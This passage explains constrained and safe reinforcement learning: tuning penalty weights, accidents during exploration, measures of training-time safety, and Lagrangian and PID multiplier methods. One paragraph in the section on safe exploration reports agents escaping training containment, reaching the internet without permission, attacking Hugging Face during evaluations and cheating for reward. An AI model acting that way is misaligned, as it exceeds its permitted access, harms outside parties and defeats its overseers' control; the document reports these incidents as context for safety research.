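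These fixed weights were too far apart to represent careful tuning. A designer who had tried weights of 0.001 and 0.01 on the half-cheetah might have found a good compromise. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that weights don't transfer between robots, but it provides only weak evidence that a learned weight beats one tuned for the specific robot.

### How many runs does tuning take?

Ramirez and colleagues counted the training runs it took to tune the penalty weight for a problem with one requirement. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits while keeping at most 50% of its connections active, using a penalty proportional to the share of connections that were active.

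A penalty weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of connections active and a weight of 1 left 25.3%, so the weight needed to reach the target lay between them. The researchers then searched by bisection, repeatedly trying the midpoint on a logarithmic scale and keeping the half of the range that contained the target. The next four runs left 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0% and 46.9% active. The seventh, with a weight of 0.221, left 50.5% active, and they accepted it because it was within one percentage point of the target. Each run takes about eight minutes, so such a search takes nearly an hour. They say that a constrained method can solve the problem in one run of about eight minutes.

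A suitable weight was far easier to find for this network than for the ants. The active share fell steadily as the weight rose, which is why bisection worked. Missing the target also did little harm. Ramirez and colleagues write that the sparsest network performed worse because of its sparsity, but its accuracy on the training data was 99.97%, the same as that of the densest. A designer who only needed to keep the active share under 50% could have stopped at the second run.

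Their other experiment has a much narrower target. They trained a simple classifier to sort 400 points into two classes of equal size, and required its average predicted probability for the first class to be at least 70%. Since only half the points belong to that class, the classifier has to give up some accuracy. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100:

- The 14 smallest, up to a weight of 1, gave average probabilities between 50% and 54%.
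- A weight of 2.15 gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%.
- The five largest gave 89% or more, and the classifier did no better than guessing.

None of the 20 fixed weights came within a percentage point of 70%. The researchers then solved the same problem with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty weight during training, like the collision fine in the car example. The designer chooses a step size, which determines how far this weight, called the multiplier, moves at each update, rather than choosing the weight itself. Using the same 20 numbers as step sizes, the researchers hit the target with 15 of them, at an accuracy of 84%. The five smallest failed. One was zero, so the multiplier never moved, and the other four moved it too slowly to reach the right value before training ended.

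In a footnote, Ramirez and colleagues say that a finer sweep may well find a working weight between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier in the successful runs settled within that gap, at about 1.83. A fixed penalty might therefore solve this problem, but the experiment shows how narrow the range of working weights is. Those weights probably span at most a factor of about 2, while the successful step sizes span a factor of more than 46,000, from 0.00215 to 100.

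This 2025 study tests many more weights than the robot experiments of 2017 and 2018, and it tests the rival method over an equally wide range of settings. But neither of its tasks involves reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an ant that stops moving also stops finding out how to earn reward, which is probably why the ants trained with a weight of 5 failed. The study leaves out this effect, since a classifier sees the same 400 points however badly it performs.

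### Several requirements at once

If a designer tries seven weights for each requirement, one requirement takes seven training runs. Two take 49, because every weight for the first has to be tried with every weight for the second, and five take 16,807. Tuning the weights one at a time doesn't reliably avoid the extra runs, because changing one weight can make the agent fail a requirement whose weight was already tuned. For example, a heavier penalty for crossing dangerous ground may send the agent on a detour that drains its battery.

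Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first three of these searches at the games company Ubisoft. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time. The second search added a requirement to stay out of lava 99% of the time, and the third added a requirement to avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. The weights ranged from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

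| Requirements | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did well at the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

The second search was harder as well as larger, and both contributed to the decline. Looking at a marker barely interferes with reaching a goal, while avoiding lava interferes a great deal. Each combination was also tested with only one trained agent, so repeating the search might have produced a few more successes, or none instead of two. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a cleverer search would help to some extent, but the third search used about a billion steps of simulated experience without finding an acceptable agent.

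A Lagrangian method adjusts all the multipliers in one run, so the number of runs doesn't grow in this way. It worked for every requirement that Roy and colleagues tested on its own. When they imposed five at once, the agent met all five but never learned to reach the goal, much like the ants that earned no reward. It was stuck because any improvement would have meant breaking a requirement for a while.

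The researchers solved this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then met all six. The original five included the three that none of the 343 combinations of fixed weights had satisfied together, so the agent solved a harder problem in one run. The comparison isn't quite even, because this run lasted 10 million steps instead of 3 million and the agents in the grid search had no goal-reaching requirement.

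### Tuning the alternatives

Methods that adjust the weight have their own settings, which affect the results. Achiam and colleagues also tested a Lagrangian method with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.01, and the larger worked better. They explain that if the step size is too small, the multiplier rises too slowly to enforce the limit, and if it is too large, the agent overreacts to violations and becomes too cautious. In tasks with a simpler robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the agent within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. ICLR Blogposts reports that the half-cheetah reproduction needed a larger step size than the original. Tessler and colleagues' method still worked, although the step size was large enough to break one of the assumptions behind their proof that it converges.

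Other adaptive methods are less sensitive to their settings. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) found that removing the upper bound on their method's multiplier reduced performance by only 0.3% on average. Changing the setting that controls how random the updated policy is reduced it by 7.4%. They also compared their method with three other constrained methods on six robots with speed limits. No method's average final cost was more than 17% over the limit on any robot, but rewards varied widely. On the humanoid, the worst method earned 471 and the best 4,530. In those tests, a poor choice of constrained method mostly reduced reward, whereas a poorly chosen fixed weight can just as easily produce an unsafe agent.

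A fixed weight can also be much easier to choose if the penalty applies only to cost above the limit. If the warehouse robot has a limit of 10 and loses 0.4 for each expected unsafe step above it, always taking route A scores 2 and always taking route B scores 8 − 0.4 × 10 = 4. An even mixture of the two averages exactly 10 unsafe steps, so it incurs no penalty and scores 5. This mixture is the best policy at any weight above 0.3, whereas the ordinary fixed penalty makes the robot always take route A at those weights.

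Mathematicians call this an exact penalty. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces an algorithm that uses one, and reports that its penalty weight is easy to tune and that the same value suits different tasks and limits. In its experiments, the algorithm did better than a Lagrangian method, which was too cautious. The developers were assessing their own algorithm, but the warehouse example shows why their claim about tuning is plausible, since the weight only has to be large enough.

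## Why does a weight that is right at the end not keep the agent safe while it learns?

Suppose the designer has solved the tuning problem, and the best policy for the penalised reward stays within the limit. Training still has to find that policy, and the agent runs many others on the way. Call them π₀, π₁ and so on up to the last, π_K. If the agent runs each for one episode, the expected number of unsafe steps over the whole of training is

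$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} J_c(\pi_k)$$

If training succeeds, a good weight keeps the final policy within the limit, but it doesn't guarantee that earlier policies will stay within it. They may happen to be safe, for instance if the agent starts by barely moving. Even a heavier penalty may not make the early policies safer, and a very small example shows why.

### The first accident

A delivery robot makes the same trip every day. It can take a safe path, which pays 1, or a short cut, which pays 2. The short cut leads to an accident on one trip in ten, and the designer has set a penalty of 50 for each accident. The short cut's true value is therefore 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3, so the safe path is better. Any penalty above 10 would have made it better, so the designer has left plenty of room for error.

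The robot starts with no information about the accidents. It tries each path once, keeps a running average of the reward from each, and then always takes the path with the higher average. Unless its first try at the short cut causes an accident, the short cut's average is 2 and the safe path's is 1, so the robot keeps taking the short cut until it has an accident, which takes ten tries on average. The short cut's average then almost always drops below 1, and the robot takes the safe path from then on. Training has found the best policy, but only after the robot has had an accident.

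Raising the penalty to five million would not have prevented or delayed that accident. The penalty applies only when an accident happens. Until then, the robot receives the same 1s and 2s, so it has the same averages and makes the same choices. In general, the penalised reward at each step is r_t − λc_t, which equals r_t for every λ as long as the cost c_t is zero. An agent that starts with no knowledge of the hazard and learns only from the rewards it receives will therefore behave the same way at every weight until its first unsafe step. This is also true if an algorithm adjusts the weight during training, because the cost is still zero until that step.

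A heavier penalty makes a second accident less likely, though it has no effect on the first. If the first accident comes on try n and the penalty is P, the short cut's average becomes 2 − P/n. With a penalty of 11, this is still above 1 if n is 12 or more, so in nearly a third of cases the robot keeps taking the short cut after its accident. With a penalty of 50, it does so only if the first accident comes after try 50, which happens in about 0.5% of cases.

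Many learning algorithms also keep exploring after they have found the best choice. If the robot picks a path at random on one trip in ten, it takes the short cut on one trip in twenty and has an accident about once every 200 trips. This rate is also the same at any penalty, because the robot ignores the averages when it picks at random. The designer can lower it only by making the robot explore less.

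To avoid the first accident, the robot needs information that it can't get from the reward. If the designer gives the short cut a starting estimate of −3, the robot never takes it, but a designer who knows that much could close the short cut instead. A very low starting estimate for every untried path would also prevent the accident, but the robot would then never try anything new.

This problem matters only when training can affect the world outside a simulator. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in which agents misused the company's own systems to reach the internet without permission. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports another escape from a restricted training environment that September. In July, OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company Hugging Face during evaluations. OpenAI names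 cheating for higher reward as a primary driver of that attack and says that a training run had reinforced similar cheating. The agents could earn reward for cheating, which is a different problem from a badly chosen penalty weight.

### Why one accident may not be enough

The delivery robot needed only one accident to learn because the accident followed directly from its choice. Often the harm comes some time after the choice that caused it. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that even a carefully designed penalty works only after the agent has broken the constraints "enough times" for the penalty's effect to spread through its estimates.

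In a simple example, a car passes three positions on its way to a wall and can brake in time only at the first. It estimates how good each position is, and whenever it moves on, it updates the estimate for the position it has left, using its current estimate for the next one. The first crash lowers only the estimate for the third position, the one right before the wall. On the second run, the car lowers its estimate for the second position after moving on to the third, and then crashes again. On the third run, it learns that driving on from the first position is a mistake only after it has done so, when it is too late to brake. It brakes on the fourth run, after three crashes.

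A heavier penalty would not reduce the number of crashes, because the estimates still move back only one position per run. Algorithms that store and replay past experience can learn to brake after fewer crashes, but they still need at least one. An agent may also generalise, so that crashing into one wall makes it more likely to avoid others, but it has to discover each hazard separately when the hazards have little in common.

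Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping*, show how much prior knowledge can help. Their agent had to reach a target in a maze, gaining 10 points for success and losing 10 for running into the edge of the maze or a hole in the middle. A person first steered the agent through 500 runs. The researchers used these runs to produce about 7,200 examples of good moves and 16,000 of bad ones, and trained a network to tell which moves were acceptable in each position. An agent limited to moves the network classified as acceptable started with higher rewards than an unrestricted one, because it avoided the heavily penalised collisions, and it also finished with higher rewards.

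That person's 500 runs gave the algorithm examples of bad moves, which the penalty could not provide. When Pham and colleagues removed the human demonstrations, their algorithm had to collect its own examples, partly by letting agents fail.

### The beginner and the expert need different weights

The right penalty weight depends on what the agent could gain by being less careful, and this changes as its skills improve.

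In the warehouse, a fully trained robot prefers route A round the edge to route B through the corner at any weight above 0.3, so a weight of 0.35 is safe at the end of training. Suppose a beginner can drive straight through the corner but gets lost on the longer route round the edge, so route A scores 0. Route B has a return of 8 and 20 unsafe steps, so it scores 8 − 0.35 × 20 = 1, and the beginner does better by taking it. Only a weight above 0.4 would make route A the better choice. Once the robot has learned to follow the edge, route A scores 2, and a weight of 0.35 is enough.

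The weight needed to keep the agent safe can also rise as the agent becomes more skilled. If a half-trained robot drops two out of every three parcels on every route, its returns are a third of their final values, and route A overtakes B at a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3. At a weight of 0.2, the robot would stay on the safe route while it was half-trained and start driving through the corner once it became skilled, so a designer who tested it halfway through training would find nothing wrong.

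These examples are only arithmetic, and how far the necessary weight moves in a real training run depends on the task. But they also show that improving the agent's score at every update does not guarantee safety during training. At a weight of 0.35, a robot that stands still scores 0, a beginner on route B scores 1 and an expert on route A scores 2. A robot that went through these stages in order would improve every time, while its unsafe steps per crossing would go from 0 to 20 and back to 0. Ray and colleagues reject steady improvement in a single reward as a definition of safety on the related ground that it confuses task performance with safety.

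If the designer instead chooses a weight high enough for every stage of training, the agent may stop learning. Suppose the beginner is clumsy everywhere, so that its first crossings, whichever route it takes, earn 0.5 and include two unsafe steps on average. Their score is 0.5 − 2λ, which is below zero for any weight above 0.25. The robot then does better by standing still, and it may never get the practice it needs to become both safe and useful. But the trained robot needs a weight above 0.3 to stay out of the corner, so no fixed weight both encourages the beginner to practise and keeps the trained robot safe.

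The ants that Achiam and colleagues trained with a weight of 5 probably got stuck in this way. Pham and colleagues also warn that high collision penalties can discourage exploration, but they didn't test this by varying the penalty. Random exploration may get an agent past the difficult stage, so a heavy penalty doesn't always leave it stuck.

Instead of fixing the weight, a designer could start with a low one and raise it as the agent improves, but the agent would have little reason to be careful while the weight was low. Constrained methods adjust the weight automatically, though the adjustment tends to lag behind the agent's behaviour.

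### Penalising near misses

An agent that has to learn from penalties should ideally receive them before it causes harm, so the designer can penalise it for coming close to a hazard. Dalal and colleagues tested this idea in four simulated tasks.

In two of the tasks, the agent controlled the velocity of a ball and had to keep it close to a target that jumped to a new place every two seconds. The ball moved along a line of length 1 in one task and inside a cube with sides of length 1 in the other, and the episode ended if it left this region. In the other two tasks, the agent fired a spaceship's engines to reach a fixed target without touching the walls of a corridor in one task and a diamond-shaped arena in the other. The agent earned up to 1 point per step in the ball tasks, depending on how near the ball was to the target. In the spaceship tasks, it earned 1,000 points for reaching the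 target and nothing before that.

The penalty was 1 point for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship, which matched the scale of the rewards. It applied whenever the agent came within a certain margin of the boundary. Dalal and colleagues tried six margins, from 0.08 to 0.23, and trained ten agents with each margin in each task, 240 in all. After every training episode they ran a test episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

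Agents violated the boundary at every margin in every task, and a significant share of the episodes ended in a violation. Violations showed no clear trend as the margin grew, even though a wider margin gives an earlier warning. The best margin was also different for each task, so a designer would have had to search for it each time.

The researchers then compared the best margin for each task with no penalty and with their own method, a safety layer that changes the agent's chosen action just enough to keep the agent away from the boundary. With the safety layer, none of the ten agents in any of the four tasks had a violation in the test episodes.

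In the ball tasks, the near-miss penalty helped somewhat. Agents with the penalty earned more than agents without it, and their running total of violations levelled off sooner and at a lower number. In the spaceship tasks, neither kind of agent learned a reasonable policy, and the penalty made the results worse, with heavily negative scores. The likely reason is that the ship kept running into the penalised zone long before it first found the target, so the rewards gave it almost no guidance towards the target. Only the agents with the safety layer learned to reach the target. Crashes never cut their episodes short, so they had more time to find it.

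This is good evidence that penalising an agent near the boundary, even with the best of six margins, doesn't keep it inside while it learns. But Dalal and colleagues varied the width of the penalised zone, not the size of the penalty, so the experiment can't show how the ball would have behaved under a penalty of 10 or 100 points. They also counted violations in test episodes rather than during training, when an agent usually adds random exploration to its actions and probably has more accidents.

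The comparison with the safety layer was also uneven. Before training began, the layer had learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions in each task, and each of those episodes ended if the agent hit the boundary. The count of zero violations excludes any from that phase, and the agents with the near-miss penalty had no such pretraining. Dalal and colleagues reply that operators of real systems often have suitable records already. They add that a data centre can set its temperature alarm below the dangerous level and have a cautious backup controller take over when the alarm goes off. In such a system, hitting the boundary while collecting data would be inconvenient but not dangerous.

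### Measuring safety during training

Counting violations suits Dalal and colleagues' requirement that there never be any. A limit on expected cost is harder to monitor, because a policy can break it without causing harm. Suppose the delivery robot's limit is one accident in 20 trips. A robot that always takes the short cut has an expected rate of one in ten, so it is over the limit from the start, even if it makes its first nine trips without an accident.

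The most direct measures are the total cost of training and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step. Another family of measures goes by the name of regret, the total amount by which a learner falls short of some standard while it learns. If the standard is the limit d, the simplest version is

$$\sum_{k} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

Here an episode with an expected cost of 10 below the limit cancels one that is 10 above it. The stricter version counts only the excess, so nothing cancels:

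$$\sum_{k} \max\big(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

The choice between them can determine whether a training run looks safe. For example, suppose three invented runs each have 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. For simplicity, each policy's actual cost equals its expected cost.

| Unsafe steps per episode | Total cost | Cost rate | Regret with cancelling | Regret without cancelling |
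|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25,000 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 and 0 in turn | 25,000 | 0.025 | 0 | 12,500 |
| 250 for the first 100 episodes, then 0 | 25,000 | 0.025 | 0 | 22,500 |

Only the last column distinguishes the three runs. The robot in the third run spent a quarter of its time doing something unsafe for the first 100 episodes, but a measure that allows cancelling offsets this against the 900 perfectly safe episodes that followed. The three runs may be equally bad if the unsafe steps only wear out the floor. But if those steps put people at risk, a worker standing nearby in the first 100 episodes has reason to prefer the measure without cancelling.

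That measure depends on a policy's expected cost, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers have to estimate it from the episodes that the agent ran. Suppose a policy takes 50 unsafe steps in half its episodes and none in the rest, so that it just meets the limit of 25. If researchers apply the formula to single episodes, the policy appears to break the limit by an average of 12.5, because the formula counts the excess in the bad episodes without subtracting the shortfall in the good ones. Averaging the costs of several episodes before applying the formula reduces this error but may hide a real breach.

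Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate and treat it as a form of regret. They argue that it directly reflects how many unsafe things happened. They also argue that equal total costs usually mean equal risk, so a measure should count all the cost, not just the part above the limit. They want it to cover everything the agent did during training, whereas Dalal and colleagues count from separate test episodes. Dividing by the number of steps allows only a rough comparison between runs of different lengths. If the third run in the table continued for another 9,000 episodes without an unsafe step, its cost rate would fall from 0.025 to 0.0025, although the harm would be the same.

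Ray and colleagues acknowledge this. They also concede that, because the cost rate is an average, a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, even though the swings are clearly worse. They still consider the cost rate a good measure on balance.

The cost rate can miss, for example, how long an agent stays unsafe without a break. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) measures this as the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps in an episode, divided by the episode's length. It takes the worst episode in each batch of training data and averages these values over the batches, separately for each third of training. The paper's reasoning is that staying in a danger zone for a long time is worse than briefly crossing its edge several times, and also teaches the agent less about where the edge is.

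Eckel and colleagues tried their measure on a task in which an agent has to get as close as it can to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone around it. Episodes lasted 50 steps, and the cost limit was 5. On the hardest version, two constrained algorithms had the same cost rate of 0.11. One was Achiam and colleagues' CPO, and the other was WCSAC, which tries to limit the average cost of the worst half of episodes. But in the last third of training, the measure was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which correspond to unsafe stretches of about 10 and 25 steps. These figures average only three training runs per algorithm, so the exact gap is uncertain.

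After training, however, WCSAC's policy was the safer one, with an average cost of 0.01, while CPO's had 8.28, well over the limit. One of the rules that Ray and colleagues suggest for comparing agents ranks every agent that meets the limit above every agent that doesn't, and uses the cost rate only to compare agents that both meet it. This rule ranks WCSAC above CPO, even though WCSAC's agents spent much longer at a stretch in the forbidden zone while learning.

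The longest unsafe stretch is not enough by itself either. On the same task, a Lagrangian method had the lowest value in the last third of training, 0.19, because its agents had learned to drive through the forbidden zone by the shortest path. Their unsafe stretches were short, but they had one in every episode, and their final cost was 9. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measure together with the curve of expected cost.

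They also found that the most dangerous exploration does not always come early in training. For CPO and the Lagrangian method, which learn only from fresh experience, unsafe stretches generally became shorter as training went on. The three algorithms that also reuse old experience showed no clear trend, and their unsafe stretches sometimes grew longer towards the end. An operator who supervised these agents closely only at the start could miss the most dangerous exploration.

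## How do constrained methods find the weight during training?

Most constrained methods still train the agent on reward minus a weight times cost, but they adjust the weight during training. They raise it while the agent's cost is over the limit and lower it while the cost is under. The standard version is the Lagrangian method, in which the weight is called the multiplier. This method can find a weight that nobody could have calculated beforehand, but it raises the weight only after the agent has gone over the limit.

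### From a limit to a moving weight

The method starts from a way of writing the constrained problem as a single expression:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\big[\,J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big]$$

For any given policy, the inner minimisation chooses λ to make the bracket as small as possible. If the policy's cost is over the limit, J_c − d is positive, and increasing λ lowers the bracket without bound. If the cost is under the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0, which leaves only the return. The outer maximisation therefore excludes every policy that breaks the limit and picks the one with the highest return from the rest, which is the original problem.

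No algorithm can try every λ on every policy, so the Lagrangian method takes small steps in both. In the policy step, it holds λ still and improves the policy on J_r − λJ_c, exactly as a fixed penalty would. In the multiplier step, it measures the cost of the policy it now has. The slope of the bracket with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so a downhill step of size η gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

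The maximum keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for unsafe steps. If η = 0, λ never changes, and the method reduces to a fixed penalty at the designer's initial weight.

### The warehouse robot under a moving weight

We can apply this rule to the three warehouse routes. Routes A, B and C have returns of 2, 8 and 10 and involve 0, 20 and 40 unsafe steps. Suppose the limit is 10 unsafe steps, the multiplier starts at 0 and η is 0.002. The robot always takes the best route for the current multiplier, choosing A if it ties for best, and the algorithm updates the multiplier after every crossing.

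| Crossing | Multiplier | Route | Unsafe steps | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C | 40 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 0.06 | C | 40 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0.12 | B | 20 | +0.02 |
| 4 to 10 | 0.14 to 0.26 | B | 20 | +0.02 each time |
| 11 | 0.28 | B | 20 | +0.02 |
| 12 | 0.30 | A | 0 | −0.02 |
| 13 | 0.28 | B | 20 | +0.02 |
| 14 | 0.30 | A | 0 | −0.02 |

From the eleventh crossing on, the multiplier alternates between 0.28 and 0.30, and the robot alternates between B and A. The multiplier stays close to the right weight, 0.3, although the designer supplied only a limit and a step size. If someone doubles all the rewards, the multiplier climbs to 0.6, but a fixed weight of 0.4 would permanently send the robot through the corner.

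During training, the robot's policy still breaks the limit on each of the first eleven crossings and on every second crossing after that, which makes 505 of the 1,000 crossings. The average cost does approach the limit, at 11.4 after 100 crossings and 10.14 after 1,000, and the average return approaches 5, the best that any policy within the limit can achieve. The regret over the whole run is 140 unsafe steps if safe crossings can cancel unsafe ones, and 5,090 if they can't.

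When training ends, the robot is left with either a policy that has twice the permitted cost or one that earns 2, depending on the crossing at which the designer stops. Averaging the two multipliers gives 0.29, and the best route at that weight is B. To get the constrained optimum from this run, the designer has to keep both policies and choose between them at random before each crossing.

### What it costs to find the weight

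As long as the multiplier never falls back to zero, it equals η times the total excess so far, meaning the number of unsafe steps beyond what the limit allows. A multiplier that starts at zero can therefore reach the right weight λ* only after the agent has built up a total excess of

$$\frac{\lambda^*}{\eta} = \frac{0.3}{0.002} = 150$$

unsafe steps. The first eleven crossings produce exactly this total: two by route C, each 30 over the limit, and nine by route B, each 10 over. With doubled rewards, the robot has to build up 300, and it makes 22 crossings over the limit instead of eleven. So rescaling the rewards no longer changes where the robot ends up, but it still changes how much harm the robot does on the way.

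A larger step size reduces the number of unsafe steps during training, but only up to a point. With η = 0.02, a single crossing by route C raises the multiplier to 0.6, and the robot never takes that route again. With η = 0.1, the same crossing raises the multiplier to 3. The robot then crosses by route A three times while the multiplier falls back to zero, takes route C again, and repeats this cycle forever. Its average cost is exactly 10, but its average return is 4 instead of 5, and one crossing in four has 40 unsafe steps.

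This robot switches to the best route at once, but a neural network needs many updates to respond to a new penalty, and a fast-moving multiplier can change again before the policy has caught up. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that existing convergence proofs, including those by Tessler's and Paternain's groups, require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. With a slow multiplier, the agent may run many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

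The right weight can also change before the multiplier reaches it. The half-trained warehouse robot needs a weight of only 0.1. Once it is skilled, it needs 0.3, so the multiplier has to rise by another 0.2, which takes another 100 unsafe steps over the limit.

Achiam and colleagues saw something similar in their simulated ants, which had to circle without leaving a narrow strip. Under the Lagrangian method, the ants stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th round of training, when they learned to run. Running took them out of the strip, and the cost rose sharply because the multiplier was still set for ants that could barely move. The multiplier usually rose enough by the end of training for the final policies to meet the limit.

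Achiam and colleagues argue that starting the multiplier very high is not enough in general to prevent this. The multiplier falls while the agent behaves safely, including before it has learned anything dangerous. If the agent then discovers an unsafe skill that increases its reward, the right weight can rise faster than the algorithm can raise the multiplier.

### Reacting sooner

In control theory, the multiplier update is an integral controller, which corrects a system according to its accumulated past error. Such controllers tend to overshoot. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit. By then the penalty is heavier than necessary, and the agent becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls until the cost exceeds the limit again, and the cycle repeats. Stooke and colleagues found such oscillation, or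 overshoot that settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym tasks where they tested the plain method. In one task, the multiplier lagged a quarter of a cycle behind the cost throughout training.

Their remedy is PID control, which engineers use in a great many industrial systems. The initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative. After each round of training, the algorithm computes three quantities:

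- Δ = J_c − d, the current excess
- I, the running total of the excess, which it never lets fall below zero
- ∂, the rise in cost since the previous round, which it counts as zero if the cost fell

It then sets the multiplier to

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

where the three constants K are settings that the designer chooses. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is essentially the plain Lagrangian method with step size K_I. The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as the cost goes over the limit and drops it as soon as the cost comes back. The derivative term can raise the penalty while the cost is still under the limit, if it is climbing quickly. The integral term has to stay, because the other two vanish once the cost is steady at the limit, and without it there would be no penalty left to hold the cost there.

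A simplified case shows why the proportional term calms the oscillation. Suppose a single number x describes the policy, f(x) is a loss that the algorithm tries to reduce, and the constraint is g(x) = 0. If the updates are small enough to treat as continuous, x obeys

$$\ddot{x} + \big[\,f''(x) + \lambda\, g''(x) + \beta\, g'(x)^2\,\big]\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\, g'(x) = 0$$

This resembles the equation for a mass on a spring. The last term pulls x towards the point where the constraint holds, and it pulls harder as the multiplier's learning rate α increases. The expression in square brackets acts as friction. Under the plain method, β is zero and the friction depends on how the two functions curve, so there may be very little. The proportional term, which has strength β, adds a multiple of a square to the friction, and this addition is never negative.

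Stooke and colleagues trained Doggo, a four-legged Safety Gym robot with twelve joints, to reach a series of goals in a field dense with hazards. They set the cost limit at 50 per episode and tried a wide range of step sizes. With the plain method, larger steps reduced the oscillation and eventually removed it, but the agent earned less reward. In a related task, they traced the loss of reward to a multiplier swinging between its extremes, which made the agent alternate between pursuing reward and avoiding cost. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation at moderate step sizes and kept returns high.

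They measured safety during training with the stricter version of regret, in which safe policies can't cancel unsafe ones. Adding the proportional term improved this score in all four tasks at every step size below 0.1, with results averaged over four training runs each. In a further test, the derivative term prevented overshoot and made the cost approach the limit more slowly.

Stooke and colleagues also made their method less sensitive to the scale of the reward. At each update, they rescaled the cost's influence on the policy to match the reward's. With this rescaling, multiplying or dividing all the rewards by ten hardly changed the learning curves. Without it, the curves differed dramatically. A designer who uses this method can therefore change the reward's units without retuning the multiplier's settings.

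*Saute RL* (2022), which introduces a rival method, had less success with PID control. Even after considerable tuning, it found no significant difference between the PID version and a plain Lagrangian one. When the task was driving a simulated car to a goal, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without. But one episode in a hundred had a cost above 83 with PID control, compared with 64 without. Both studies come from groups that were promoting their own algorithm, so the safest reading is that PID control can reduce violations considerably where oscillation is the main problem, and may do little elsewhere.

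No tuning of PID control could stop the warehouse robot from alternating between routes. Every route has a cost of 0, 20 or 40, so a robot that switches immediately to the best route for the current weight can't settle at a cost of 10, however the weight is adjusted. Damping helps only if the policy changes gradually and can settle at a cost in between, as a neural network's policy often can.

### An older method in disguise

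The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, is a remedy for this kind of oscillation. It keeps the multiplier but adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation, so a large violation incurs a large penalty even before the multiplier has had time to rise.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that PI control, which is PID control without the derivative term, is closely related to the augmented Lagrangian method. For an equality constraint, such as a cost of exactly 10, the two methods produce the same sequence of solutions if the proportional setting equals the coefficient of the squared penalty and the starting values match. For an inequality, such as a cost of at most 10, the sequences differ, but the points where the methods can settle are the same. Safety limits are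 normally inequalities, so only this weaker result applies to them. *SPPID* (2026) extends the connection to full PID control in continuous time.

The link explains why PI control can solve some problems that defeat the plain method, as well as calming its oscillation. In the earlier sine-cosine example with a limit of 0.5, the penalised objective has a peak at the right answer, and an algorithm that moves downhill can't stop on a peak. Near that point, the augmented method minimises

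$$\cos x + 0.58\,(\sin x - 0.5) + \tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,(\sin x - 0.5)^2$$

The squared term curves upwards, and once κ exceeds about 1.54 it turns the peak into a valley, so an algorithm that starts close enough can settle at the right answer. This could matter for policies whose networks can't randomise freely, since their trade-off curves may have similar dents.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien warn that a larger proportional setting reduces oscillation and lets the algorithm reach more solutions, but slows learning if it is too large. The value needed depends on the solution, which the designer doesn't yet know, so the setting still requires tuning. They also warn that the equivalence holds only if the algorithm updates the multiplier after every step of the main learner. Stooke and colleagues built their algorithm on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that normally takes several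 steps on each batch of experience, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their agents.

### A last policy that can be trusted

Many guarantees for Lagrangian methods concern the average over a whole run. As the warehouse robot shows, an average may be a poor guide to the policy in use when training ends, which researchers call the last iterate. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) presents two algorithms whose policies themselves approach the constrained optimum, so the designer can keep the last policy.

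In its experiment, a standard method of the same type oscillated, and its last policy broke the constraint. PID control hardly oscillated, but its last policy earned far less than the best achievable return. Both new algorithms came close to the optimum, one after some early oscillation and the other with almost none. Such a guarantee would help the designer of the warehouse robot, who would no longer have to decide when to stop training. But it doesn't cover the policies that the agent runs before it gets close to the optimum.

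Calvo-Fullana and colleagues gave up on finding a single final policy of the usual kind. No fixed pair of weights trains their monitoring robot to divide its time correctly between its two regions and the hub. They point out that the Lagrangian method has the same weakness, because at each moment it also solves a problem with fixed weights. Whenever training stops, the robot keeps whatever policy the weights at that point produce.

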